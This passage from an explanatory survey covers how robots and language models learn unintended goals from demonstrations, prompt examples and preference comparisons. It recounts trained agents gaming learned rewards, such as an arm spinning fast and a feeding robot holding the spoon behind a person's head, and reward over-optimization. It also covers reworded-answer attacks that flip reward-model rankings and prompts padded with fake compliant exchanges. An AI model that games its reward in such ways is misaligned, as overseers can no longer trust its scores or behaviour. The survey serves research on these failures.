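The researchers then tested their advice, which was to record 50 demonstrations with one object in each of 32 places. Four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. In eight new places, the trained robots succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time, respectively.

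These figures depend on the robots' vision network having been trained on a large collection of images before the demonstrations were used. When the researchers started from random weights instead, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Thirty-two places were therefore enough only with the earlier training.

High scores in new places don't fully show which goal the robot learned, either. In the pouring task, the red coaster was always about ten centimeters to the right of the mug, so a robot that always put the bottle down at that spot would score as well as one that looked for the coaster. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Adding more kitchens can't distinguish the two goals if the coaster is in the same position relative to the mug in each.

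### Reward models that have seen few failures

Many recent reward models for robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Such a model takes an instruction and a video of the robot and returns a score for each moment, so it can score many tasks without a new set of success images for each. Engineers use the scores to train robots further or to choose among possible actions.

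*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three recent reward models with human judgments of real robot videos. GVL prompts a vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to judge the video, while Dopamine fine-tunes one to predict scores. ReWind learns from successful recordings and altered versions of them. The paper measures how often each model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as a person did. Guessing would match the person half the time.

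| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

Most of the models' errors were scores that were too high. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In another video, nuts spilled outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

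ReWind's training suggests one reason. In a successful recording with T frames, the model learns to give frame t a score of t/T, so the halfway point gets 0.5. Time and progress always increase together in such recordings, so these recordings alone can't teach the model to tell the two apart. ReWind's negatives are successful recordings that a program has shuffled or otherwise altered. They can teach the model that frames should come in a certain order, but none of them shows spilled nuts.

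A common test for these models checks whether their scores follow the order of the frames in expert videos. It has the same weakness, because a model that had learned only to recognize passing time would do very well on it.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures such as grabbing the wrong object are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt.

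The examples came from the same benchmark and tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller for tasks with no recorded failures. Even if accuracy rose ten percentage points from the top of the range for tool use, the model would still be wrong in more than a quarter of comparisons. The experiment supports collecting failures, but it doesn't show that a lack of them explains all of the model's errors.

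Tian and colleagues also consider other explanations and remedies. Vision-language models have already been trained on internet videos of accidents, but those videos rarely show robots or come with human judgments of what went wrong. Cameras don't record force or touch, although people could judge the same attempts without sensing either. Reward models could also estimate their own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues reply that if a model has learned only from successes, it is very hard to calibrate how often it labels a failure as a success. They are more open to writing some requirements as formal rules, which could work alongside a learned reward.

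Making robots fail on purpose can be slow and dangerous, and simulated failures may miss the physical details that matter. But robots already fail often during testing and ordinary use. Researchers usually filter out those recordings because they want good demonstrations for robots to copy. Tian and colleagues ask them to keep and share the recordings, especially those of failures that at first look like successes.

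## Language models given examples in a prompt

A language model can use examples in its prompt immediately. Its weights don't change, so the examples mainly help it select a task from what it already knows. A handful can therefore be enough, and when several rules fit the examples, the model's earlier training strongly influences which one it follows.

### Ten examples with two unknowns

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the value of one unknown, then the other, and then gives the answer. The prompt also stated the rule that the computer asks for any unknown values and gives the result once it has them all.

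Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

Every example had exactly two unknowns, so the need to ask a question always occurred together with a request to evaluate something. At least three rules fit the examples, and they differ in how many questions the computer should ask.

| Rule | No unknowns | One unknown | Two unknowns | Three unknowns |
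|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher behaved as if it had learned the third rule. Adding an example with one unknown would have contradicted only the second rule. Separating the first rule from the third requires an example with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, which the computer answers immediately.

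### Examples that are ambiguous on purpose

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people with the language models of the time on six tasks of this kind. Each task was to label sentences X or Y according to one feature, such as whether the sentence mentioned an indoor location, while a second feature, such as whether its subject was human, also varied.

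In one experiment, people and models saw two labeled sentences and an instruction. Either of two features could explain the labels, and the instruction named the right one. People labeled a third sentence perfectly in five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback did almost as well, but models that were smaller or lacked this training did poorly.

Another experiment used up to 20 labeled sentences and no such instruction. Because the two features vary independently, a few sentences are usually enough to tell them apart, and an ideal learner would then make almost no mistakes. People and models all did worse than an ideal learner would, but the best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted.

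Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 short series of ambiguous examples from four of the tasks. This raised its performance on the other two tasks to the level of text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar series in which only one feature varied did not help. The model seems to have learned to look for examples that distinguish two features, which it could learn only if its training included such examples.

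*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which of two features a model uses to label text when the 16 examples in its prompt fit both. In one prompt, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the two features gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both davinci and text-davinci-002 labeled these reviews by sentiment much more often than by subject.

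They also tried to steer the models toward the less usual feature. The table shows the share of test pairs that text-davinci-002 labeled by that feature. Each pair consists of two sentences, and the usual task is to decide whether the first implies the second.

| What the prompt contained | Government text or fiction | Length of the second sentence | Words shared by the two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
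| 16 ambiguous examples | 29% | 27% | 39% |
| The same, with an instruction naming the feature | 71% | 34% | 35% |
| The same, with meaningful labels instead of 0 and 1 | 96% | 23% | 36% |
| Eight of the 16 replaced by examples that fit only the alternative | 66% | 40% | 52% |

Eight counterexamples should be more than enough to eliminate a rule, but after seeing them the model could only guess about shared words, and meaningful labels sometimes worked better. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly recognize a familiar task instead of working out the rule from the examples. Adding one dialogue with no unknowns might therefore not have corrected Gopher, even though it would logically settle the matter.

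On average across all the tasks, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the alternative feature from 30.5% to 54.7%. The same instructions slightly lowered the feature's use by davinci, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Copying wording, labels and length

Models also reproduce the form of their examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) examines prompts in which every worked solution begins with "Let's think step by step". The model learns to begin its own solution that way, partly because other fragments, such as the word "Question:", recur before the phrase. This copying is useful, but a model can pick up an accidental pattern in the same way. For example, researchers reported in 2021 that models favor the most common label among the examples and the labels of the last few. Si and colleagues had to correct for both tendencies.

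More examples can make such copying worse. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) gave two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT Neo 2.7B, between 2 and 32 examples in which one category contained only long texts and the other only short ones. The models generally began to classify texts by length at around eight examples, and the effect usually grew as more were added, since length matched category in every one.

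In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and model families, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on sorting software requirements into types. Some did worse when the prompt contained too many examples, even though the examples were relevant, and the best number of examples varied by model.

Engineers who can afford only a few examples often choose those most similar to the new case. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares this with methods that also reward diversity. One of them picks each example x by the score

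α × (similarity of x to the new case) + (1 − α) × (difference of x from the examples already chosen)

With α = 1, the prompt may contain several near-copies of one example, and a lower α makes the examples less alike. The method measures similarity on a numerical summary of each text, so it varies the features that summary captures. It doesn't check whether length or wording still correlates with the label.

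### Right answers from unintended rules

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are much better at finding rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three of them 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color, and had to state the rule they found.

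OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than people did (73%). But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude found the rarest colors, sorted them by the digits that stood for them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. The digits were arbitrary, so this rule would fail if someone renumbered the colors.

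The comparison with people is imperfect because people saw pictures instead of digits and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. When the models saw pictures, the mismatch reversed, and o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%, often because it misjudged the size of the grid. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood its examples.

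### When examples contradict the instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether a written rule now outweighs examples by putting the two in direct conflict. For instance, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". Up to 50 invented turns follow in which the assistant answers "EU" instead, and then the user asks a new question.

The 13 models differed widely. With fixed answers like these, and averaged over all numbers of turns, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49%, and Qwen3 235B 1%. After three contrary turns, seven of the 13 models followed it 50% of the time or less. Scores on a difficult science test did not predict which models would keep following the instruction.

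Models resisted better when the task required a full response, such as translating into Russian after examples in French. The average rose from 27% to 43%. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two further tasks. One was to classify each question as science or humanities, which requires attention to the question but gives one-word answers. The models were swayed as easily as with "USA". The other was to write varied sentences about a fixed topic, which requires no attention to the question, yet the models resisted at least as well as with translation. Models apparently copy identical answers much more easily than varied ones.

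The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as to say that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, but only 6% of instructions to say the opposite. In such cases, earlier training makes one response more likely, much as it did when Si and colleagues tried to steer models away from a familiar task.

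Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate from under 20% to 64% with fixed answers, and from 57% to 92% with full responses. It also raised Hermes-4 70B's rate from 2% to 68% with fixed answers, although the model sometimes reasoned its way to the right answer and then gave the wrong one.

In a weaker model, a much smaller contradiction, even a single sentence, can undo a stated rule. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. For example, the model might be told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, such instructions raised the probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59%. But when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the text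 to complete, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the instruction, the added sentence had almost no effect. The experiment tested only one model, which answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show how often this happens in current systems.

How much a model relies on the examples or on a stated rule also depends on its training. *Watch and Learn* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on visual puzzles improved by 17 to 22 points when the training prompts left the rule unstated, but by only about 12 when they stated it. The model trained with stated rules had learned to read the rule and paid less attention to the examples. Examples also don't reliably help a model follow an instruction, even when they are consistent with it. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), adding three examples to simple written directives produced no statistically significant improvement.

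### How many examples a description is worth

An ideal learner would not always put the instruction first. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate how much weight it should get. In their test, a model sees n numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and has to predict the next one. The prompt may also describe the mean, for instance as drawn from a normal distribution around m = 510 with a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction is

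(c × m + n × average of the numbers) / (c + n), where c = 60² / 10² = 36

The description thus counts as much as 36 examples. The best prediction is 519 if four numbers average 600, and 586 if 200 numbers do, so hundreds of examples should largely override even a precise description.

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the benefit that an ideal learner would get from this description. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models predicted almost as well as the ideal learner. When the prompt added that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 also reduced their reliance on it by about the right amount if the numbers contradicted it.

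A task description helps much less when it might be wrong, unless the learner also has examples that show whether it applies. For a task defined by five unknown numbers, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a very precise description is worth about 106 examples if it certainly applies, but fewer than five if there is a 10% chance that it belongs to a different task. Once the learner has seen 100 examples, the doubtful description is worth about 84 additional examples, because the first 100 have shown whether it applies. Written instructions and examples can therefore be more useful together than either is alone.

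This calculation assumes that the examples distinguish between the possible tasks. Gopher's examples did not, because each dialogue with two unknowns fitted the stated rule and the mistaken one equally well. Hundreds more such dialogues would have given no evidence against the instruction, so an ideal learner would have used the instruction to choose between the two rules.

Current models often follow a stated rule over contrary examples if they reason before answering, but do so much less dependably if they don't. The evidence is limited because Nguyen and colleagues gave the reliability of the description as a number, which real instructions rarely do, and Camassa and Shiller tested no more than 50 contrary turns. Their paper mentions attacks that exploit the same weakness by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied with harmful requests.

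### Goals that disappear with the prompt

Shah and colleagues define a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be seen as performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. Gopher's behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, but only while those ten dialogues were in its prompt. The model's weights don't contain the goal. A developer who puts faulty examples at the start of every conversation will see the same mistake every time, but can stop it by deleting the examples.

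Prompt experiments therefore can't show whether a goal would survive a change of subject, a contrary instruction or further training. Asking the model what it will do is a poor substitute for testing this. When Camassa and Shiller asked Llama 3.3 70B to predict its next answer, its predictions followed the instruction only 14% of the time, although its actual answers nearly always did.

The results also may not predict how the same examples would affect a model in training. A model that ignores eight counterexamples in a prompt might learn from them if it were trained on them, and a model that follows a written rule in a prompt might not follow it after training on examples that contradict it.

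## Reward functions learned from comparisons

Developers who want a goal to persist beyond the prompt train it into the model's weights, often with a reward. People can usually tell which of two attempts is better, even if they can't write a formula for the reward or demonstrate the task. Developers therefore collect these judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The agent then learns by trial and error to get higher scores from the reward model, much as the robot arms did with a success classifier.

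Each comparison contains a better example and a worse one, so the learner always sees a negative example. But the two usually differ in many ways, and the choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952. It turns the scores of two attempts, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person will choose B:

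P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the family watches two recordings of its robot clearing the table. In A the robot leaves a cup behind, and in B it clears everything, so the family chooses B. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, the formula gives that choice a probability of 73%. If B's score is 4, the probability is 95%. If the scores of 1 and 2 were reversed, the probability would be only 27%, and training would raise B's score and lower A's. Training repeats this for all the comparisons. A recording's score is the sum of the scores of its moments, so the model also learns to score moments that nobody compared directly.

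A small error in these scores can barely affect how the model ranks the recordings, yet cause serious problems when an agent trains on the scores. Suppose the true reward for a robot arm is minus its distance from a target, and the reward model has learned this plus a hundredth of the arm's speed. In the recordings, distances range from 0 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 5, so the error is at most 0.05 and the model ranks nearly every pair correctly. An arm resting on the target scores 0, but an arm spinning at a speed of 200, half a unit from the target, scores −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. No recording shows such a speed, so the comparisons can't correct this error, and an agent trained to raise its score is rewarded more for spinning than for resting on the target.

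### Accurate rewards, useless robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced almost exactly this failure using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a correct reward function, which the researchers used to decide which recording in each pair was better and later to check the trained robots. The robots themselves trained only on the learned reward.

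The researchers produced good and bad recordings by taking a robot that had mastered the task and replacing some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair from 40, 120 or 324 recordings, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They tested the reward models on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other recordings. Each cell below gives the accuracy on those 1,770 comparisons, followed by how often the trained robot succeeded.

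| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% | 97.0% |

With the largest set, 52,326 comparisons, the Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the recordings, and the reward model had learned to give a little credit for speed. The arm's own training had worked, since its behavior scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the expert's scored only 3.4. On the true reward, this arm did much worse than the one trained with 780 comparisons, even though it succeeded slightly more often.

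The feeding robot learned a different mistake. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its signed position along its line of approach was nearly as good a guide as its distance from the mouth. These two measures differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth.

| Position of the spoon | Reward for being close to the mouth | Reward based on signed position |
|---|---|---|
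| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind it | −30 | +30 |

Under the second rule, holding the spoon behind the person's head scores higher than feeding the person, and the robot moved it there. The surface feature here was the spoon's position, which is relevant to the true reward but was misused. The fault therefore remained when Tien and colleagues removed the inputs unrelated to the true reward.

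### Why 52,326 comparisons were not enough

The comparisons contained less information than you might expect from their number. The true reward decided each one without error, so together they amount to a ranking of 324 recordings. Binary insertion, which places each recording in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could belong, would find the same ranking with at most 2,405 comparisons. The largest set had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many recordings.

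All of those recordings also came from the same source, an expert disturbed by random actions. An expert has no reason to spin its arm or reach behind someone's head, and random actions seldom produce either movement. The test recordings came from this source too and had the same gaps, so a reward model could do very well on them without having learned what happens in those gaps. Adding recordings of the same kind helped in Feeding, perhaps because the larger sets included more of the rare cases where the spoon went past the mouth. It also fixed the learned reward in a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on one input, forward speed. It barely helped in the other two tasks.

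An experiment with imperfect answers shows that coverage matters. One simulated person skipped every pair in which both attempts were bad but made no mistakes on the rest. The resulting reward model did at least as well on the test comparisons as one trained on all the pairs, yet the robot trained with it performed far worse. Another simulated person sometimes chose the worse attempt, mislabeling just under 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy again stayed high while the robot's performance fell sharply, and a larger set with the same share of errors seemed to do more harm than a smaller one. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% test accuracy led to worse behavior than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

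Irrelevant inputs gave the reward model more ways to go wrong. In Reacher these included the angles and speeds of the joints, and the robot's performance declined almost in proportion to how many the researchers left in. Leaving out relevant inputs was just as damaging. With one version of the feeding reward, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, but only 4% when the researchers hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

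Itch Scratching was the hardest task, because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it didn't learn to do so, even with more data, a larger network or the irrelevant inputs removed. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose dramatically. They suspect that simple correlations involving a few inputs kept the model from learning a rule that combines many.

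### Asking for new comparisons

New comparisons that include the robot's latest behavior should correct the reward, for example by ranking an arm that touches the target above one that spins, but they did not in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues. In each round, they took ten recordings from the latest version of the robot, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and then trained the reward model and the robot further. After 50 rounds, the test errors were still low and the robot still performed poorly. They also tried lowering the reward whenever the robot strayed from situations like those in the recordings, but the robot learned to exploit this penalty as well and did even worse.

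Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had somewhat more success by choosing which existing recordings to compare. They built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm when it arrives, so "keep the water calm" fits the recordings as well as "reach the goal", even though an agent could keep the water calm by standing still anywhere.

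The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of recordings. To choose the next recording to add, it estimates which one's rank, once known, would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It then asks a person to compare that recording with others on the list until it finds the right place. The program can infer all the other comparisons, since a recording preferred to the tenth on the list is also preferred to the eleventh.

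In the world with a strip of lava between the agent and the goal, agents trained with IMPEC earned an average of 17.7 points, compared with 8.7 for agents trained with ordinary comparisons. The methods differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the wrong goal across the five runs. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six worlds, but Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, and every method did badly in the sixth. Two older methods for choosing informative comparisons often did no better than choosing without a plan. Choosing comparisons actively can therefore find the pairs that separate two goals, but only if the method targets the right kind of uncertainty.

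### Length, style and agreement

Reward models for language models learn from pairs of answers in the same way, and developers use their scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often choose a longer, neatly formatted or agreeable answer because it is also better, so these surface features correlate with quality in the data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that models exploit to get high scores.

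Would a larger collection of the same kind of pairs correct this? Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that it wouldn't in a simplified model, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. They analyze direct preference optimization, or DPO, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. If differences in length are unrelated to differences in quality, the weight that training gives to length is approximately

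(2/β) × (average length difference) / (average squared length difference)

The length difference is the preferred answer's length minus the rejected one's, and the setting β limits how far training moves the model. Suppose the preferred answer is one unit longer in 60% of pairs and one unit shorter in the other 40%. The average difference is then 0.2 and the average square is 1, so the weight is 0.2 × 2/β. Going from a thousand pairs to a million makes the estimate of this unwanted weight more precise but doesn't change the weight itself, because both averages are properties of the source of the pairs.

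Training can also give length a weight even when preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones on average. This happens when differences in length and quality are correlated, because training then splits the credit for quality between the two features. The formulas hold exactly only for small score differences in the simplified model, but Moya and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with neural networks and language models.

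### Following the score too far

A reward model that slightly favors longer answers does little harm if developers optimize against it only lightly. The harm grows with more optimization, because the model being trained produces more extreme answers. Researchers call this over-optimization when the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

Human judgments are too expensive to measure this precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled the pairs, a second reward model learned from those labels, and a language model then trained on the second model's scores. As training continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. In reinforcement learning it followed the formula

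gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model's size and on the amount of comparison data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and by the time d reaches 12 all the improvement is gone.

Larger language models over-optimized about as much as smaller ones. Penalizing distance from the starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

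Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no simple law for its effect. Four years later, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one. In its experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. Each small model then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to a new question. Picking from more answers is a stronger form of optimization, so the researchers varied the number of answers and recorded the highest gold score reached. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

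The gain grows extremely slowly at this rate. If it were strictly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion. Growth is slow because comparisons provide information only about the answers they contain, and finding a much better answer by searching through more of them gets increasingly hard. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

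For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of number and diversity, because Aouad and colleagues always used 300 pairs per question. The smallest set covered two questions and the largest covered a thousand, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would have remained if all 300,000 pairs had come from the same two questions.

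### How reward models fared in 2026

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to what a user asks for. They collected 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in features such as length, formality and technical detail. For each answer, they had a language model write a request that only that answer suits. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two alternative wordings.

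The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable answer above an unsuitable one 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best result for picking the suitable answer out of all four was 49%, against 25% for guessing. Rankings also changed with the wording. The model that was best on pairs gave the same ranking for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that wrote out its ranking directly, was nearly as accurate on pairs but ranked consistently only 16% of the time.

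All 24 models are openly available, so the results may not apply to the reward models that leading companies keep private. Language models wrote the requests and answers, and Zhou and Li did not check whether a higher score on their test leads to a better assistant. Still, the test shows that length and tone are sometimes more than surface features. When a user wants a short answer, a reward model that has learned to ignore length fails, as does one that always favors long answers.

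*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) changed the wording of the answers instead. A program found the words that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o replace them with similar ones, repeating this until the reward model's ranking reversed. In a simpler attack, the program added a sentence to each answer. One pair of answers gave different dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The ranking flipped when the program added a warning to the correct answer, August 2, and added a note to the wrong answer, July 4, saying that the response was helpful and safe. The attacks worked on pairs that the reward models had originally ranked correctly. These models included two from Skywork's second series, which also supplied the best pair score in Zhou and Li's test.

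The program searched for wordings that reverse the ranking, so the study shows that such wordings exist but not how often users would encounter them. However, an agent in training also searches for high scores, so it may find wordings that no ordinary user would. The researchers tried to repair the reward models without retraining them, by learning a correction from the models' internal activity. For one Skywork model and a set of safety questions, this restored the right ranking in 81% of the pairs with added sentences but only 21% of the reworded pairs. Rewording can involve almost any word, so it leaves a less recognizable trace than an added sentence does.

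### Making the missing pairs

If ordinary comparisons don't separate quality from the features that usually accompany it, developers can make pairs that do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CROME, in which a language model first lists what should determine the quality of an answer to a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in just one of these respects. The original and the rewritten version form a new pair. This is like photographing the family's table twice from the same shelf, once with a dirty plate on it.

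A rewritten answer may differ in other ways, though. Making an explanation clearer often makes it longer, so these pairs could teach a reward model to favor length all over again. CROME therefore uses each pair a second time, under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any good there, and the correct label is a tie. The difference in length is the same as before, but now it earns nothing. For a tie, training minimizes

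−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The method cancels whatever happens to differ between the two answers, so no one has to name length or any other surface feature in advance.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B on RewardBench, a common test. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

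| Part of the test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The gains in safety and reasoning also appeared with other base models, but on difficult chat questions CROME was sometimes about three points worse than RRM. CROME was also meant to prevent errors when text is altered without changing its meaning, but it helped only slightly. Accuracy fell by about 20% after such changes, compared with 22% for RRM.

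Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of ties. In one version, a language model paraphrased an answer so that only the style should change. In another, it rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one. Every version did better than adding no ties. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and matching the content worked best on altered text. Paraphrasing can accidentally change the content as well as the style, which makes the label "tie" wrong.

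In the simplified model, adding ties reduces the weight on length but not the weight on quality. Suppose we start with the pairs in which the preferred answer is longer 60% of the time, and add an equal number of ties whose answers also differ in length by one unit, with the longer one as the nominal winner half the time. The average length difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the average squared difference stays at 1, so the weight on length, which is the ratio of the two, is halved. Ties contain no difference in quality, so they halve both the average quality difference and its average square, which leaves the weight on quality unchanged.

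Some ties are more useful than others. If a reward model already gives both answers the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate that the training signal from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 4 gives nearly ten times the signal of a difference of 0.2. They therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first, then select the ties on which its scores differ most.

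The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were merely correlated with quality in training. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training. The test data reversed these accidental correlations.

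| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties were better than 750 random ones. The number of ties mattered much less than whether they varied a detail the model had wrongly learned to use. But the researchers could make perfect ties only because they had decided which details were irrelevant. They did not establish how to produce reliable ties from real conversations or how many to add. Even with the selected ties, the model was wrong in nearly a third of the emoji cases.

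Someone also has to judge that two answers are equally good. In a comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the method, a reader distinguishes answers that look good at a glance from answers that look good after careful checking. Ties chosen by careful checkers can teach a model not to rely on first impressions, but they can't teach it about differences the checkers miss. The person who replied to the comment agrees. If a dirty glass were hidden behind the fruit bowl, the family would call that table and a bare one a tie, which would teach the robot that the hidden glass doesn't matter.

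## Language models fine-tuned on examples of good and bad conduct

Developers often fine-tune a model on example conversations to teach it to behave well when a task gives it a reason to lie, cheat or harm someone. Each conversation is a goal exemplar, and the intended invariant is something as broad as honesty or respect for human oversight. The surface features include the subject, the chat format and the assistant's stock phrases.

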